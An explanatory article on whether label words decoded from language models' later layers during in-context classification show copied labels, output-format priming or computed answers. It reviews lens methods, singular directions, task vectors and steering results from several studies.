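# Do label words in a language model's late layers show that it copies labels instead of computing the answer?

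## What are decoded directions, and what are the three explanations?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, someone who wants film reviews sorted into good and bad can write out a few reviews with their labels, add one without a label, and let the model continue the text. Researchers can translate the model's internal vectors into vocabulary words, and in the later layers those words include the task's labels, such as "negative". There are three competing explanations for this. The model may have copied the labels from the examples. It may have picked up only which answers are allowed. Or it may have worked out whether the review is good or bad, and the label word is the name of the result. Nearly all the evidence comes from short classification tasks on open-weight models, whose weights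 anyone can download, so the conclusions apply only to that setting.

### One prompt, followed through the model

Take this prompt:

```
The plot never gets going. Sentiment: negative
Two hours of stale jokes. Sentiment: negative
A warm and clever film. Sentiment: positive
I would gladly see it again. Sentiment:
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, each with an input and its label. The last line holds the query, whose label the model must supply. "Positive" and "negative" are the label words. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses this format for a standard collection of film-review sentences.

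The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-4B, a small model that recurs in this literature). After every layer the model holds one vector for each token position, called the hidden state. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it:

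$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}$$

The attention term comes from a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head gives the current position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold to the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at each position separately. So information from the demonstrations and from the words of the query can reach the final colon only through attention heads.

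The answer comes out at that final colon. The model rescales the last hidden state and takes its dot product with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. The result is the token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the softmax divides everything by the same total, the total cancels when one compares two labels:

$$\log p(\text{positive}) - \log p(\text{negative}) = (E_{\text{positive}} - E_{\text{negative}}) \cdot h$$

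Here $E$ stands for an unembedding vector and $h$ for the rescaled last hidden state. When "positive" is the right answer, this difference is the margin, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. A hidden state can move a long way towards both label words without changing the margin.

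### From a vector to a list of words

The logit lens applies a model's last step to an earlier hidden state. For example, it takes the hidden state after layer 20, skips the remaining layers, applies the final rescaling and the unembedding, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It dates from 2020, when a pseudonymous blogger tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found recognisable guesses at the next word well before the last layer. The method can work because layers add to a running sum, so a late-middle hidden state often has roughly the same coordinates as the final one. The coordinates also often differ, especially in early layers. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic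 published in 2026, instead estimates how a hidden state tends to influence later outputs.

The unembedding step can score any vector of the right length against the vocabulary, not only a hidden state. One common choice is a singular vector. Researchers find singular vectors by collecting the hidden states at the final colon for many different queries, subtracting their average, and computing the directions along which the results vary most. Yang and colleagues scored such directions in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At one layer the listed tokens were unrelated, and at the next "negative" ranked second. Another choice is a steering vector, which is the average hidden state over one set of prompts minus the average over a contrasting set. Adding it to the hidden state during a run pushes the output towards the first set, and scoring it against the vocabulary also produces a list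 of words.

A decoded direction is a direction in hidden-state space described by the tokens whose unembedding vectors it matches best. Every direction has some best-matching tokens, whether or not they are meaningful. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, and reversing it swaps the top and bottom of the token list. More importantly, the words describe what the direction would promote at the output, which may differ from whatever in the input produced it, and a direction can carry information that no word describes. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) measured what units responded to and what they wrote separately, in a transformer built so that its units would be easy to read. Most of the units in its MLP layers responded selectively to particular inputs, but only about half wrote something that decoded to a category of words.

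### Heads that copy, and two ways to test them

The suspicion of copying comes from a well-studied kind of attention head, the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines it by its behaviour on repeated random text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises B's score. In small models, two heads in different layers produce this behaviour together. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position. The later one, the induction head itself, finds the position where that information matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

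A head that applies that rule literally to the film prompt gives the wrong answer. The current token is a colon, which has occurred three times before, followed by "negative", "negative" and "positive". Matching on the colon alone doesn't favor any of the three, so the head raises both labels, and raises "negative" more because it occurs twice. The query has no effect on this result.

Olsson and colleagues also found a head that can match categories as well as exact words. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines that each paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ended in a digit labelling that combination of categories. At the colon before the digit, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, often skipping lines that shared a word but not the pattern. The same head also copied random sequences verbatim. In other models, separate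 heads have these two abilities. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole word meanings. When the token-copying heads were disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. "Copying" can therefore range from repeating a string to carrying over a meaning.

Researchers test what depends on a head by intervening on the model, because observing where the head attends does not establish this. In an ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with its average over many prompts, and measure how much worse the model performs. When Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads of small attention-only models, almost all measurable in-context learning disappeared. An ablation needs a control, which is usually to ablate the same number of random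 heads from the same layers. If ablating a component changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret because other components may do the same job.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run, instead of removing it. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one place, such as a query that praises a film and one that pans it. They save one activation from the second run, insert it at the same place in the first, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the margin shifts towards the second prompt's answer, that activation carried part of the difference between the prompts. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) points out that two patches transfer the whole difference in any transformer: replacing the changed words at the input, and replacing the last hidden state at the last position. The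 patches between these two are the informative ones, because they locate the layer and position at which the information has moved elsewhere.

### The three explanations

Suppose that a decoded direction at the final colon lists label words. The copying explanation needs splitting in two before anyone can test it.

Blind copying raises a label because it appears in the prompt, whatever the query is. Examples are the literal colon-matcher above and a pull towards the most recent label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found such a pull in three small models, along with a group of heads that normally cancels it. Matched copying raises the label of demonstrations whose class matches the query's. On the film prompt, it would take "positive" from the third line, because that review and the query both praise a film.

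Output-format priming makes all the allowed labels more likely, such as "positive" and "negative", without choosing between them. Blind copying can have the same effect in a prompt with equal numbers of each label. Their effects differ when one label is more frequent, or when an allowed label never occurs in the prompt. An experiment by Curth and colleagues illustrates how priming differs from answering. They tested models on short stories about families, where the answer was always one of fourteen words such as "aunt" or "grandson". At each layer they added up the probability on all fourteen words, and separately checked whether the highest-ranked of the fourteen was correct. The sum can be close to one even when the highest-ranked word is correct no more often than chance.

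Task computation means working out the query's class, in any form, before or apart from naming it. For example, the hidden state might separate praise from complaint along a direction that matches no label word. The logit lens would then miss the computation even though it had already happened.

| Explanation | Label scores on the film prompt | If the query becomes a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| Blind copying | both rise, "negative" more | no change |
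| Matched copying | "positive" rises | "negative" rises instead |
| Output-format priming | both rise equally | no change |
| Task computation | perhaps neither at first, then "positive" | the internal class changes, then "negative" rises |

Changing the query distinguishes blind copying and priming from matched copying and task computation, but it doesn't distinguish the last two from each other, which is most of the difficulty.

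### Why "copying or computing" may be a false choice

Matched copying requires the model to first form some representation of the query's class. Gao and Gao studied prompts in which "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" follows complaints. In their account, attention heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with a class stored at each label token, then copy the labels that match. They call these induction heads "keyed on a class". Describing this result as either copying or computing would be accurate for only one step of it.

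Nothing in a model's training links an arbitrary label like "foo" to a pleasant evening, so the model has to get the word from the prompt, however well it has classified the query. Evidence that it copied "foo" is therefore not evidence against task computation. With "positive", the model can also reach the label through the word's meaning. Because the hidden state is a sum, several routes can add to the same label's score in the same run.

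Someone who favours the copying explanation could reasonably reply that matching the query to a demonstration might take little computation. Olsson and colleagues describe the looser kind of induction as a nearest-neighbour rule, in which the model finds similar text earlier on and continues the way that text did. If two reviews count as similar because they share a few telling words, the lookup could succeed with very little judgement of sentiment. But the model has done most of the task before it copies anything if it can match two reviews that praise a film in quite different words. The dispute therefore depends largely on what the match uses, which the word list doesn't show.

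### What a reader of model internals has at stake

Suppose an auditor decodes a hidden state and finds "negative" near the top of the list. That word means the model judged the review to be bad only if the model worked out the sentiment and then named it by the word's ordinary meaning. Under blind copying, the same word would have appeared for a rave review. Under output-format priming, "positive" would appear close beside it, and the auditor would have learned the format of the task. Under matched copying, the model has placed the review in a class, but the word for that class comes from the demonstrations, so "negative" could mean praise if the prompt used it that way.

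Barez and colleagues stress that lenses of this kind show what one can recover from a hidden state, which may not be what later layers use. So even if the auditor is right that the state encodes a verdict on the review, they could still be wrong that the verdict produced the answer.

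## What exactly appears, and at which layers?

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed account of label words in hidden states. They tested seven open-weight models, from Gemma-2B to Llama3-70B, on six classification datasets. At every layer they measured how well the hidden states sort the queries by class, and for Llama2-70B they also turned the main directions of those hidden states into words. Label words appear, though the early evidence is thin on half the datasets, and the layer at which they appear varies widely.

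### From a thousand queries to ten words

In three of the datasets, the model classifies a single text. SST-2 has film-review sentences labeled "positive" or "negative", SUBJ has sentences labeled "subjective" or "objective", and TREC has questions labeled with one of six types, such as "location" or "number". In the inference datasets SNLI, RTE and CB, the model decides whether the second of two statements follows from the first. The labels are "true" and "false", plus "maybe" in SNLI and CB.

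Yang and colleagues put eight random demonstrations before each query and ran up to 1,000 queries per dataset. For one layer of Llama2-70B, the hidden states at the last token form a matrix $H$ with a row for each query and 8,192 columns. With the average row subtracted, a singular value decomposition splits it into three factors:

$$\bar{H} = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are the singular vectors, ordered by how much the queries vary along them, and $\Sigma$ holds those amounts. Yang and colleagues scored the first ten vectors against the vocabulary. The printed lists have ten tokens per layer, apparently the best match for each vector, since a word such as "humor" can appear twice in one list.

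Subtracting the average removes anything that the prompt adds equally to every hidden state, including a constant push towards all the allowed labels. So if a direction decodes as "negative", the queries differ from one another along it. Class may not be the reason they differ, though. If the demonstrations change from query to query, the number of times each label occurs changes too, and blind copying would then also produce differences.

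### Separability and alignment

Yang and colleagues split classification into two problems: whether the hidden states form distinct groups by class, and whether the model's output step can read those groups.

Separability concerns the grouping. Take two classes, A and B, and a direction $u$. The share of the $n$ queries that fall on the correct side of a flat boundary at right angles to $u$ is

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\#\{i \in A : u \cdot h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : u \cdot h_i < 0\}\Big)$$

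The maximum separability $S^*$ is the highest value of $S(u)$ over all directions. Their theorem is that the model's accuracy cannot exceed it:

$$\text{accuracy} \le S^*$$

The proof is that a model choosing between two labels already uses a flat boundary, perpendicular to $E_A - E_B$, the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors. That boundary can't be more accurate than the best flat boundary. Other tokens in the vocabulary can only lower accuracy, by outscoring both labels.

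The model reaches the bound under two conditions. For every query, one of the two labels must outscore all other tokens, which Yang and colleagues call output alignment. $E_A - E_B$ must also point the same way as the best separating direction, which they call directional alignment. For tasks with more than two labels, they apply the same reasoning to each pair.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose all good reviews are at (3, 0), all bad ones are at (−3, 0), and the label difference is (0, 1). The groups are separable, but the margin is zero for every review, so the model scores both labels equally. If later layers move the good reviews to (3, 1) and the bad ones to (−3, −1), every answer is right, although the distance between the groups has hardly changed.

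The theorem alone constrains very little. With at most 1,000 points in 8,192 dimensions, some direction will almost always split the queries perfectly, however they are labeled, so $S^*$ is close to 100% by default. The useful quantity is the test accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured instead. They trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) on half of the hidden states and tested it on the other half, where a split that only fitted the training points would fail.

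They measured output alignment as the accuracy of the logit lens at each layer. For directional alignment, they used several quantities, including the angle between the label difference and the top two singular vectors, and the share of total variance along the label difference.

### Two phases

When the prompt includes demonstrations, the measurements follow the same pattern in all seven models. In the early layers, separability rises quickly while directional alignment stays low. Then separability levels off and all the alignment measures rise sharply together. The effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which the queries vary substantially, grows in the early layers and shrinks once alignment begins its sharp rise. Without demonstrations, the effective dimension only grows, and alignment rises much less.

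*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) describes a similar order in language models more generally, in which early layers process the context and later layers form the prediction.

Llama2-70B answered 80.57% of queries correctly with eight demonstrations in the prompt and 0.24% with none, averaged over the datasets. Yet the classifier separated the classes almost equally well in both cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model sorts the queries by meaning even without demonstrations, which mainly help it turn the sorting into an answer. Raising the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 likewise barely changed separability but steadily increased alignment.

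Much of the 80-point gap could come from the model learning to reply with a label at all. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the correct label scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50% on SST-2, so the near-zero accuracy without demonstrations means that the model usually continued the text with some other word. Even without demonstrations, each SST-2 query ended in "Sentiment:", so the prompt in which the classes were separable already named the relevant property.

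Demonstrations can also change the grouping itself, at least on other tasks. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, built classification tasks from the models' hidden states. They picked a direction, labelled each sentence by which side its hidden state fell on, and gave the model up to several hundred of these labelled sentences. Across eight instruction-tuned models, the two classes became easier to separate in the final layer as demonstrations accumulated, provided that the hidden states varied a lot along the chosen direction. When they varied little, the geometry barely changed and accuracy stayed low.

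Xiong and colleagues saw the same tightening for the direction that best matched the dataset's ordinary labels, so it isn't limited to unfamiliar classes, which a model has no prior reason to sort. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues used a measure that reflects how compact each class is, whereas a classifier's accuracy can stay flat while the classes tighten. They also used far more demonstrations. So Yang and colleagues' finding holds for a handful of demonstrations and familiar tasks, and doesn't establish that demonstrations never affect separability.

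### Which words, at which layer

Alignment brings the label words into the lists. In Llama2-70B on SST-2, the jump from unrelated tokens to "negative" occurs between layers 20 and 21. Logit lens accuracy begins to rise at about the same depth. The table gives the corresponding point for each dataset, along with the task-related words in the ten-token list.

| Dataset | Allowed labels | Layer (of 80) | Related words in the list |
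|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | abbreviation, entity, description, human, location, number | 19 | Geography, name, map, location, alphabet |
| SST-2 | positive, negative | 21 | negative |
| RTE | true, false | 22 | correct |
| CB | true, maybe, false | 23 | True, opposition |
| SNLI | true, maybe, false | 25 | unknown, similarity, Correct |
| SUBJ | subjective, objective | 52 | objective, subject |

"Late" is a loose description, because the change comes about a quarter of the way through the model on TREC and SST-2 and about two thirds of the way through on SUBJ.

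The lists also differ a lot in quality. On SUBJ, "objective" tops the list at layers 52 and 53. On TREC, most of the words at layer 19 name topics or kinds of answer, and only "location" is a label. The lists for the three inference tasks are much weaker. At layer 22 on RTE, "correct" appears with "urch", "Boh", "currency" and "subscribe". On SNLI, "opposite" already appears at layer 24, before the supposed change, and none of the three labels appears at layer 25 or 26. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how often a suggestive word would appear among ten tokens by chance, and a reader who knows the task will easily find connections.

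The words for the inference tasks become convincing only deeper in the model. Around layer 50, the directions that persist from one layer to the next decode as "false", "uncertain", "neutral" and "unlikely" on SNLI, and as "true", "unlikely", "uncertain" and "False" on CB. By layer 70, "maybe" also appears on both datasets.

For SUBJ, the list at layer 51 already contains "opinion", "facts", "genre" and "description", one layer before "objective" appears. These words describe the distinction the task asks about, but none of them is a label. The model's grasp of the task therefore appears at layer 51 if one looks for words about the task, and at layer 52 if one looks for its labels.

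The layer at which a label word appears also depends on the readout. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens recovers upcoming output words at earlier layers than the logit lens does. Layer 21 is therefore where the unembedding step first reveals "negative", but the information could have been there sooner in another form.

### Label words fade again at the end

For each pair of consecutive layers, Yang and colleagues computed how much of each leading direction of the first layer lies within the space that the second layer's directions span. The second layer has retained a direction if nearly all of it lies in that space, and has filtered it out if little of it does.

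In most layers after the change, the retained directions decode to words about the task, while the filtered ones decode to fragments. On TREC at layer 70, for example, the retained directions decode to "date", "number", "location", "currency" and "description", and the filtered ones to "mas", "fit" and "Salt".

In the last few layers this reverses. At layer 80 on SUBJ, the filtered directions decode as "subject", "humor" and "jective" (the end of "subjective" or "objective"), and the retained ones include "Thom", "Em" and "Guillaume". The reversal isn't complete, since TREC keeps "description" at layer 80, and CB keeps "maybe" while losing "false". Logit lens accuracy also dips slightly at the end. Yang and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that final layers tend to add frequent, uninformative tokens. The label words are clearest some way before the output, so an auditor who decoded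 only the last layer's directions could miss them.

### Sentiment words when the labels are digits

All the lists so far come from prompts that contain the label words, so the model could have copied them. In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility by replacing "negative" and "positive" with arbitrary digits such as 1 and 4. They gave Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model, sixteen SST-2 demonstrations, half from each class.

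They kept the top three principal components of the hidden states at each layer, the same kind of direction that Yang and colleagues decoded. They also asked a language model to extract task-related words from a few samples. Each layer's score was the highest probability that any of its three components gave to any of those words. The score peaked sharply at layer 15.

Decoding the hidden states directly produced only fragments such as "unge" and "verso" at every layer. The components were much easier to read:

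| Layer of Mistral-7B | Words from the components |
|---|---|
| 6 | ixon, athan, aza, Rules |
| 15 | negative, unhappy, harsh, toxic; positive, praise, warm, happily |
| 21 | harsh, hostile, extreme, negative |
| 22 | zero, 0, negative, humor, harsh |
| 26 | zero, 0, One, Two; three, 3, Three |

The model cannot have copied "unhappy" from a label, because the only labels in the prompt were digits. It could still have drawn on the demonstrations' text, since film reviews are full of words for good and bad. But that would involve carrying over the reviews' meaning, which is already most of the task. From layer 22 onward, the digits appear instead. Yang and colleagues ran a comparable test with symbols as labels and also found that the real label words appeared before the symbols.

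In other models, Sun and colleagues located the sentiment components at layers 18 and 19 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layers 42 and 44 of 80 in Llama3-70B, and layers 53 and 56 of 80 in Qwen2-72B. These layers are between about 53% and 70% of the way through the models.

Results on other tasks were mixed. A hate-speech dataset gave "harmful", "toxic" and "illegal", and SUBJ gave "opinion" and "evaluation". For pairs of questions that might be duplicates, the words were "both", "neither" and "dual", which fit any prompt about two things and don't indicate whether the questions match. On TREC, clear words emerged for definitions, locations and dates, but the "human" type gave "scientists", "universal" and "physics", and abbreviations gave nothing.

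When Sun and colleagues removed the demonstrations, the sentiment lists largely vanished, though a stray "praise" remained at layer 15. This is compatible with the finding that classes are nearly as separable without demonstrations. The lists are drawn from the top principal components, which capture only the directions of greatest variation, whereas a classifier can use a sentiment direction that accounts for very little of the variation. Demonstrations appear to make the class difference one of the largest differences between queries.

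To test whether the negative component influences the answer, Sun and colleagues added varying amounts of it to the hidden state at layer 15. Over the whole range, the score of the label for negative reviews rose almost linearly by about two units, and the other label's score fell by about as much. They plotted no random direction for comparison, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to push the two scores steadily in opposite directions. The component that decodes as a sentiment word therefore helps select a label unrelated to sentiment.

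Sun and colleagues also traced the step between the sentiment words at layer 15 and the digits at layer 22 to a small group of attention heads, mostly in layers 18 and 19. These heads attend to the demonstrations' labels, most strongly to those of the query's own class. When they swapped the attention that 20 of these heads gave to the two classes, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 11%, while random swaps left it at 99%. On a two-way task, a score so far below 50% suggests that the model mostly switched to the opposite label. Before this step, the label tokens also have to take in information from their own reviews. Blocking attention from the labels to those reviews cut accuracy to 56%, compared with 97% for random blocking.

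So on this task, Mistral-7B both represents sentiment in words the prompt never used as labels and takes the digit from the matching demonstrations.

### Keeping only ten directions

If the leading directions of the hidden states contain the answer, discarding the rest should make the answer easier to read. Yang and colleagues centred the hidden states, kept only the ten leading directions, added the average back, and applied the unembedding step. They chose the directions without using class labels. The readout's accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points in some layers, with the largest gains just after the label words first appear. In all the models, gains were larger for classifying single texts than for inference.

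The number of directions a task needs depends on its number of classes. On two-class tasks, a single direction sometimes matched or outperformed the full hidden state. On TREC, which has six classes, keeping only one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer.

Sun and colleagues tried the same thing at layer 19 of Mistral-7B and measured accuracy on four datasets. Average accuracy rose from 69.2% to 73.5% with digits as labels, and from 77.8% to 80.5% with ordinary label words. Llama3-8B improved by similar amounts, except on SUBJ with ordinary labels, where it lost half a point.

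These gains suggest that the class is often present in a hidden state before it outweighs the other information there. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* explains the effect of demonstrations mainly in this way. On this account, a hidden state formed without demonstrations holds information for every task the text might serve, and the output is close to arbitrary. Removing selected information with a low-rank filter, which acts on only a few directions, was enough to steer models towards the intended task.

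## How much can a decoded label word prove by itself?

A decoded label word by itself proves almost nothing about how the model chose its answer. A model that answers "negative" must finish with a hidden state that favours "negative", whether it worked out the review's sentiment, copied the word or guessed among the allowed answers. The word is informative only alongside other evidence, such as which queries produce it and what happens to the answer when someone alters the corresponding direction in the hidden state.

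### Every answer ends at its label word

The model outputs the token with the highest score. So it answers "negative" exactly when, for every other token $w$,

$$(E_{\text{negative}} - E_w) \cdot h > 0$$

This condition concerns only the output step, so it holds whatever the earlier layers did. Applying the logit lens to the last layer repeats the output step's calculation, so Yang and colleagues can treat lens accuracy at that layer as the model's ordinary accuracy. Because the hidden state is a running sum, some layer before the end must add the push towards "negative".

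Bayes' rule makes the consequence precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{copying} \mid \text{word})}{P(\text{computation} \mid \text{word})} = \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{copying})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{computation})} \times \frac{P(\text{copying})}{P(\text{computation})}$$

Both explanations predict a late label word with near certainty, so the first ratio on the right is about one. Someone who thought the two explanations were equally likely before decoding the hidden state should still think so afterwards.

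The argument covers only words the model is about to output. When Sun and colleagues used digits as labels, outputting a digit did not require "unhappy" to appear at layer 15, so that word is much better evidence than a late "negative".

### A toy model with two labels

Take a model with a two-dimensional hidden state and two labels, A and B, whose unembedding vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The example is an invention to isolate the logic, and none of its numbers come from a real model. Each query ends with the hidden state

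$$h = (3, 3) + s\,(0.5, -0.5)$$

The first part raises both labels equally, and $s$ determines which one scores higher. When $s = 1$, the state is (3.5, 2.5), so A scores 1 nat higher than B. When $s = -1$, B scores higher by the same amount. If every other token scores below 2, the logit lens ranks the two labels at the top for every query. The explanations differ in what $s$ depends on.

| Behaviour of $s$ | What it stands for | Accuracy with balanced classes | Main direction after centring |
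|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | output-format priming | 50%, by guessing | none |
| follows the last demonstration's label | blind copying | about 50% | A against B, or none if all queries share their demonstrations |
| follows the query's class | matched copying or task computation | 100% | A against B |

Centring subtracts the average hidden state, so it removes (3, 3) from every query. When the priming is constant, nothing is left, so no label word can appear in the decomposition, even though both labels were at the top of every list before centring.

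With blind copying and varied demonstrations, half of the centred states are at (0.5, −0.5) and half at (−0.5, 0.5). The same is true when $s$ follows the query's class. The singular vectors depend only on $\bar{H}^{\top}\bar{H}$, and for $n$ queries both cases give

$$\bar{H}^{\top}\bar{H} = \frac{n}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Reassigning the queries to different points only reorders the rows of $\bar{H}$, so this product doesn't change. The main direction is therefore (1, −1) in both cases, up to length and sign. Its two ends decode as A and B in both models, even though one model is always right and the other guesses.

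If all queries share the same demonstrations, centring removes blind copying along with the priming. Yang and colleagues say in their main text that they chose the demonstrations at random, but not whether each query had its own set, so their singular vectors alone don't rule out blind copying.

One variant instead paired each query with the demonstrations most similar to it. These demonstrations probably tend to share the query's class, so a model that copied the most common label would often be right, and $s$ would follow the query's class without the model comparing anything.

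Priming can survive centring if its strength varies. Suppose the hidden state is $(c, c)$, with $c$ between 2 and 4 depending on the query. The main direction after centring is then $(1, 1)$, which raises or lowers both labels together. Distinguishing this from a direction that favours one label over the other requires the scores of both labels, because a list of only the best-matching word for each direction would show a label in both cases.

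### Task vectors and function vectors

Much of the interest in decoded directions comes from two 2023 papers. In one of them, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave a model demonstrations of a task and saved the hidden state at the last position from an intermediate layer. They then inserted this saved state, called a task vector, into a prompt with no demonstrations. For example, the state at the final arrow of "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" can make a model complete "big →" with an opposite.

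In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues built a similar vector from the outputs of attention heads chosen for their measured causal effect on the answer. Adding this function vector to a hidden state can make the model perform the task without any demonstrations.

Both kinds of vector often decode to words related to the task. Todd and colleagues tested whether these words explain why a function vector works by trying to rebuild the vector from them. The rebuilt vector didn't work properly, so the original must have contained something useful that the words left out.

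Researchers often construct such vectors as steering vectors, by subtracting the average hidden state without demonstrations from the average with them. The subtraction keeps the part of the toy model that centring discards. With balanced classes, $s$ averages to zero under all three explanations, so if the average without demonstrations is (0, 0), the vector is (3, 3). It decodes to both labels and contains no information about which one is right for any query.

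Adding the same amount to both labels' scores can still restore the model's accuracy. Suppose that without demonstrations the state is only $s\,(0.5, -0.5)$, with $s$ following the query's class, and that some unrelated word scores 2. The model always outputs the unrelated word, so its accuracy is 0%. Adding (3, 3) raises both labels above that word, and accuracy rises to 100% because $s$ already gives the correct label the higher score.

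Real models could work in a similar way, since Yang and colleagues found the classes nearly as separable without demonstrations as with them. They also extracted task vectors from the outputs of induction heads and added them to the layer-30 hidden states of Llama2-70B in prompts without demonstrations, which raised accuracy substantially. Much of this gain, like the gain from demonstrations, could come from getting the model to reply with any label, so it doesn't show that the vectors carried the answers.

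### A vector that contains the labels because it sums them

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical account of what a task vector contains. They studied transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax, on a regression problem. Each prompt has demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = W x_i$, a new matrix $W$ for each prompt, and an empty token between $x_i$ and $y_i$ that plays the role of the arrow. They proved that training can settle on a solution in which the first layer writes weighted sums of the demonstrations at the arrow positions:

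$$z = \Big(\alpha_1 \sum_i \beta_i x_i,\; \alpha_2 \sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)$$

Here the $\beta_i$ are the weights on the demonstrations, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants.

Dong and colleagues work with numbers in this proof, but the formula suggests why a task vector might decode to label words. If each $y_i$ is a label's vector and still resembles that label's unembedding vector, the second half of $z$ is a mixture of label vectors. If the two negative reviews and the positive one in the film prompt have equal weights, the mixture is two thirds "negative" and one third "positive". It would decode to both words, with "negative" first, even though the query is a positive review.

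The account also limits what such a vector can do. When someone inserts it into a prompt without demonstrations, it acts as a single demonstration made of the two sums. In a one-layer model, the prediction is then proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_j \beta_j y_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}\Big)$$

The second bracket is a single number, so the query can change the size and sign of the prediction but not the line it lies on. If that line runs in the direction from one label to the other, the sign can select an answer. If it runs in the direction of the labels' plain average, the query can only raise or lower the labels together.

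To test this limit on a real model, Dong and colleagues used tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse, such as turning lowercase letters into capitals and capitals into lowercase. They proved that a predictor of this form can handle both directions only if the output's vector equals the input's or is its exact opposite. With ten demonstrations, Llama-7B scored 100% on the combined letter task, while the task vector scored 55%, usually producing the right letter but often in the wrong case. The task vector had scored 91% and 99% on the two directions separately. The theory also predicts that the vector will succeed at copying letters, and it scored 98%. If opposites have roughly opposite vectors, the theory predicts success at antonyms too, where the vector scored 73%.

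Changing one demonstration at a time in a real model also changed the extracted vector in line with the theory, and later demonstrations had more influence. This supports the weighted-sum idea, although the tasks weren't two-label classification.

In the linear models, the vectors at the arrows weren't needed for ordinary predictions, since models with and without arrow tokens did equally well. Dong and colleagues suggest that the vectors serve as a backup when training randomly drops tokens. If large models keep similar backups, a mixture of labels decoded at the right position could have little to do with the answer.

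### What a lens can miss and what it can add

We can add a third coordinate to the toy model. At an early layer the state is $(0, 0, t)$, where $t$ is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and a later layer uses $t$ to set the first two coordinates. The model has already computed the class at the early layer, but the logit lens gives both labels a score of zero there because their unembedding vectors have a zero in the third coordinate.

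A tuned lens trained on the same task would find it. Its usual form learns a matrix and an offset for each layer, so as to predict what the final layer will produce, and could learn

$$(0, 0, t) \mapsto (3 + 0.5t,\; 3 - 0.5t,\; t)$$

This puts the correct label at the top of the list at the early layer. But the lens is translating the class into a label, because the model hasn't yet added anything along either label's direction. The result would show that the class can be recovered at that layer, without showing that the model has converted it into a label.

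A tuned lens that can only rescale each coordinate and add an offset creates a different problem. It can't move information from the third coordinate into the first two, so the best it can do for those two is add their average final values, (3, 3). Both labels then top the list for every query, although the model's early state contains neither. This would look exactly like output-format priming. Training the lens on varied text reduces the risk, because the average final state would no longer favour one task's labels.

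### Vectors that work but don't decode to answers

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the effects of function vectors with what lenses can decode. The experiments used twelve tasks, such as antonyms, plurals and capital cities, each with eight phrasings. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each function vector was a steering vector built from 15 prompts with demonstrations and 15 without.

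Nadaf added the vectors to prompts without demonstrations, trying a range of layers and strengths, and counted a task as steerable if accuracy exceeded 10%. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the prompts without the vector, and counted a task as decodable if, at some layer, the right token was among the top ten for more than 10% of examples.

| Outcome | Task and model pairs (of 72) |
|---|---|
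| Steerable and decodable | 58 |
| Steerable only | 10 |
| Decodable only | 3 |
| Neither | 1 |

Nadaf mostly found answers that were steerable but not decodable, having expected the reverse. On capital cities in the base Llama model, steering reached 88% while the lens peaked at 5.6%. Nadaf also states that steering matched or beat the lens on every task in every model, but the full results show the lens at 100% and steering at 92% for English-to-Spanish translation in base Mistral.

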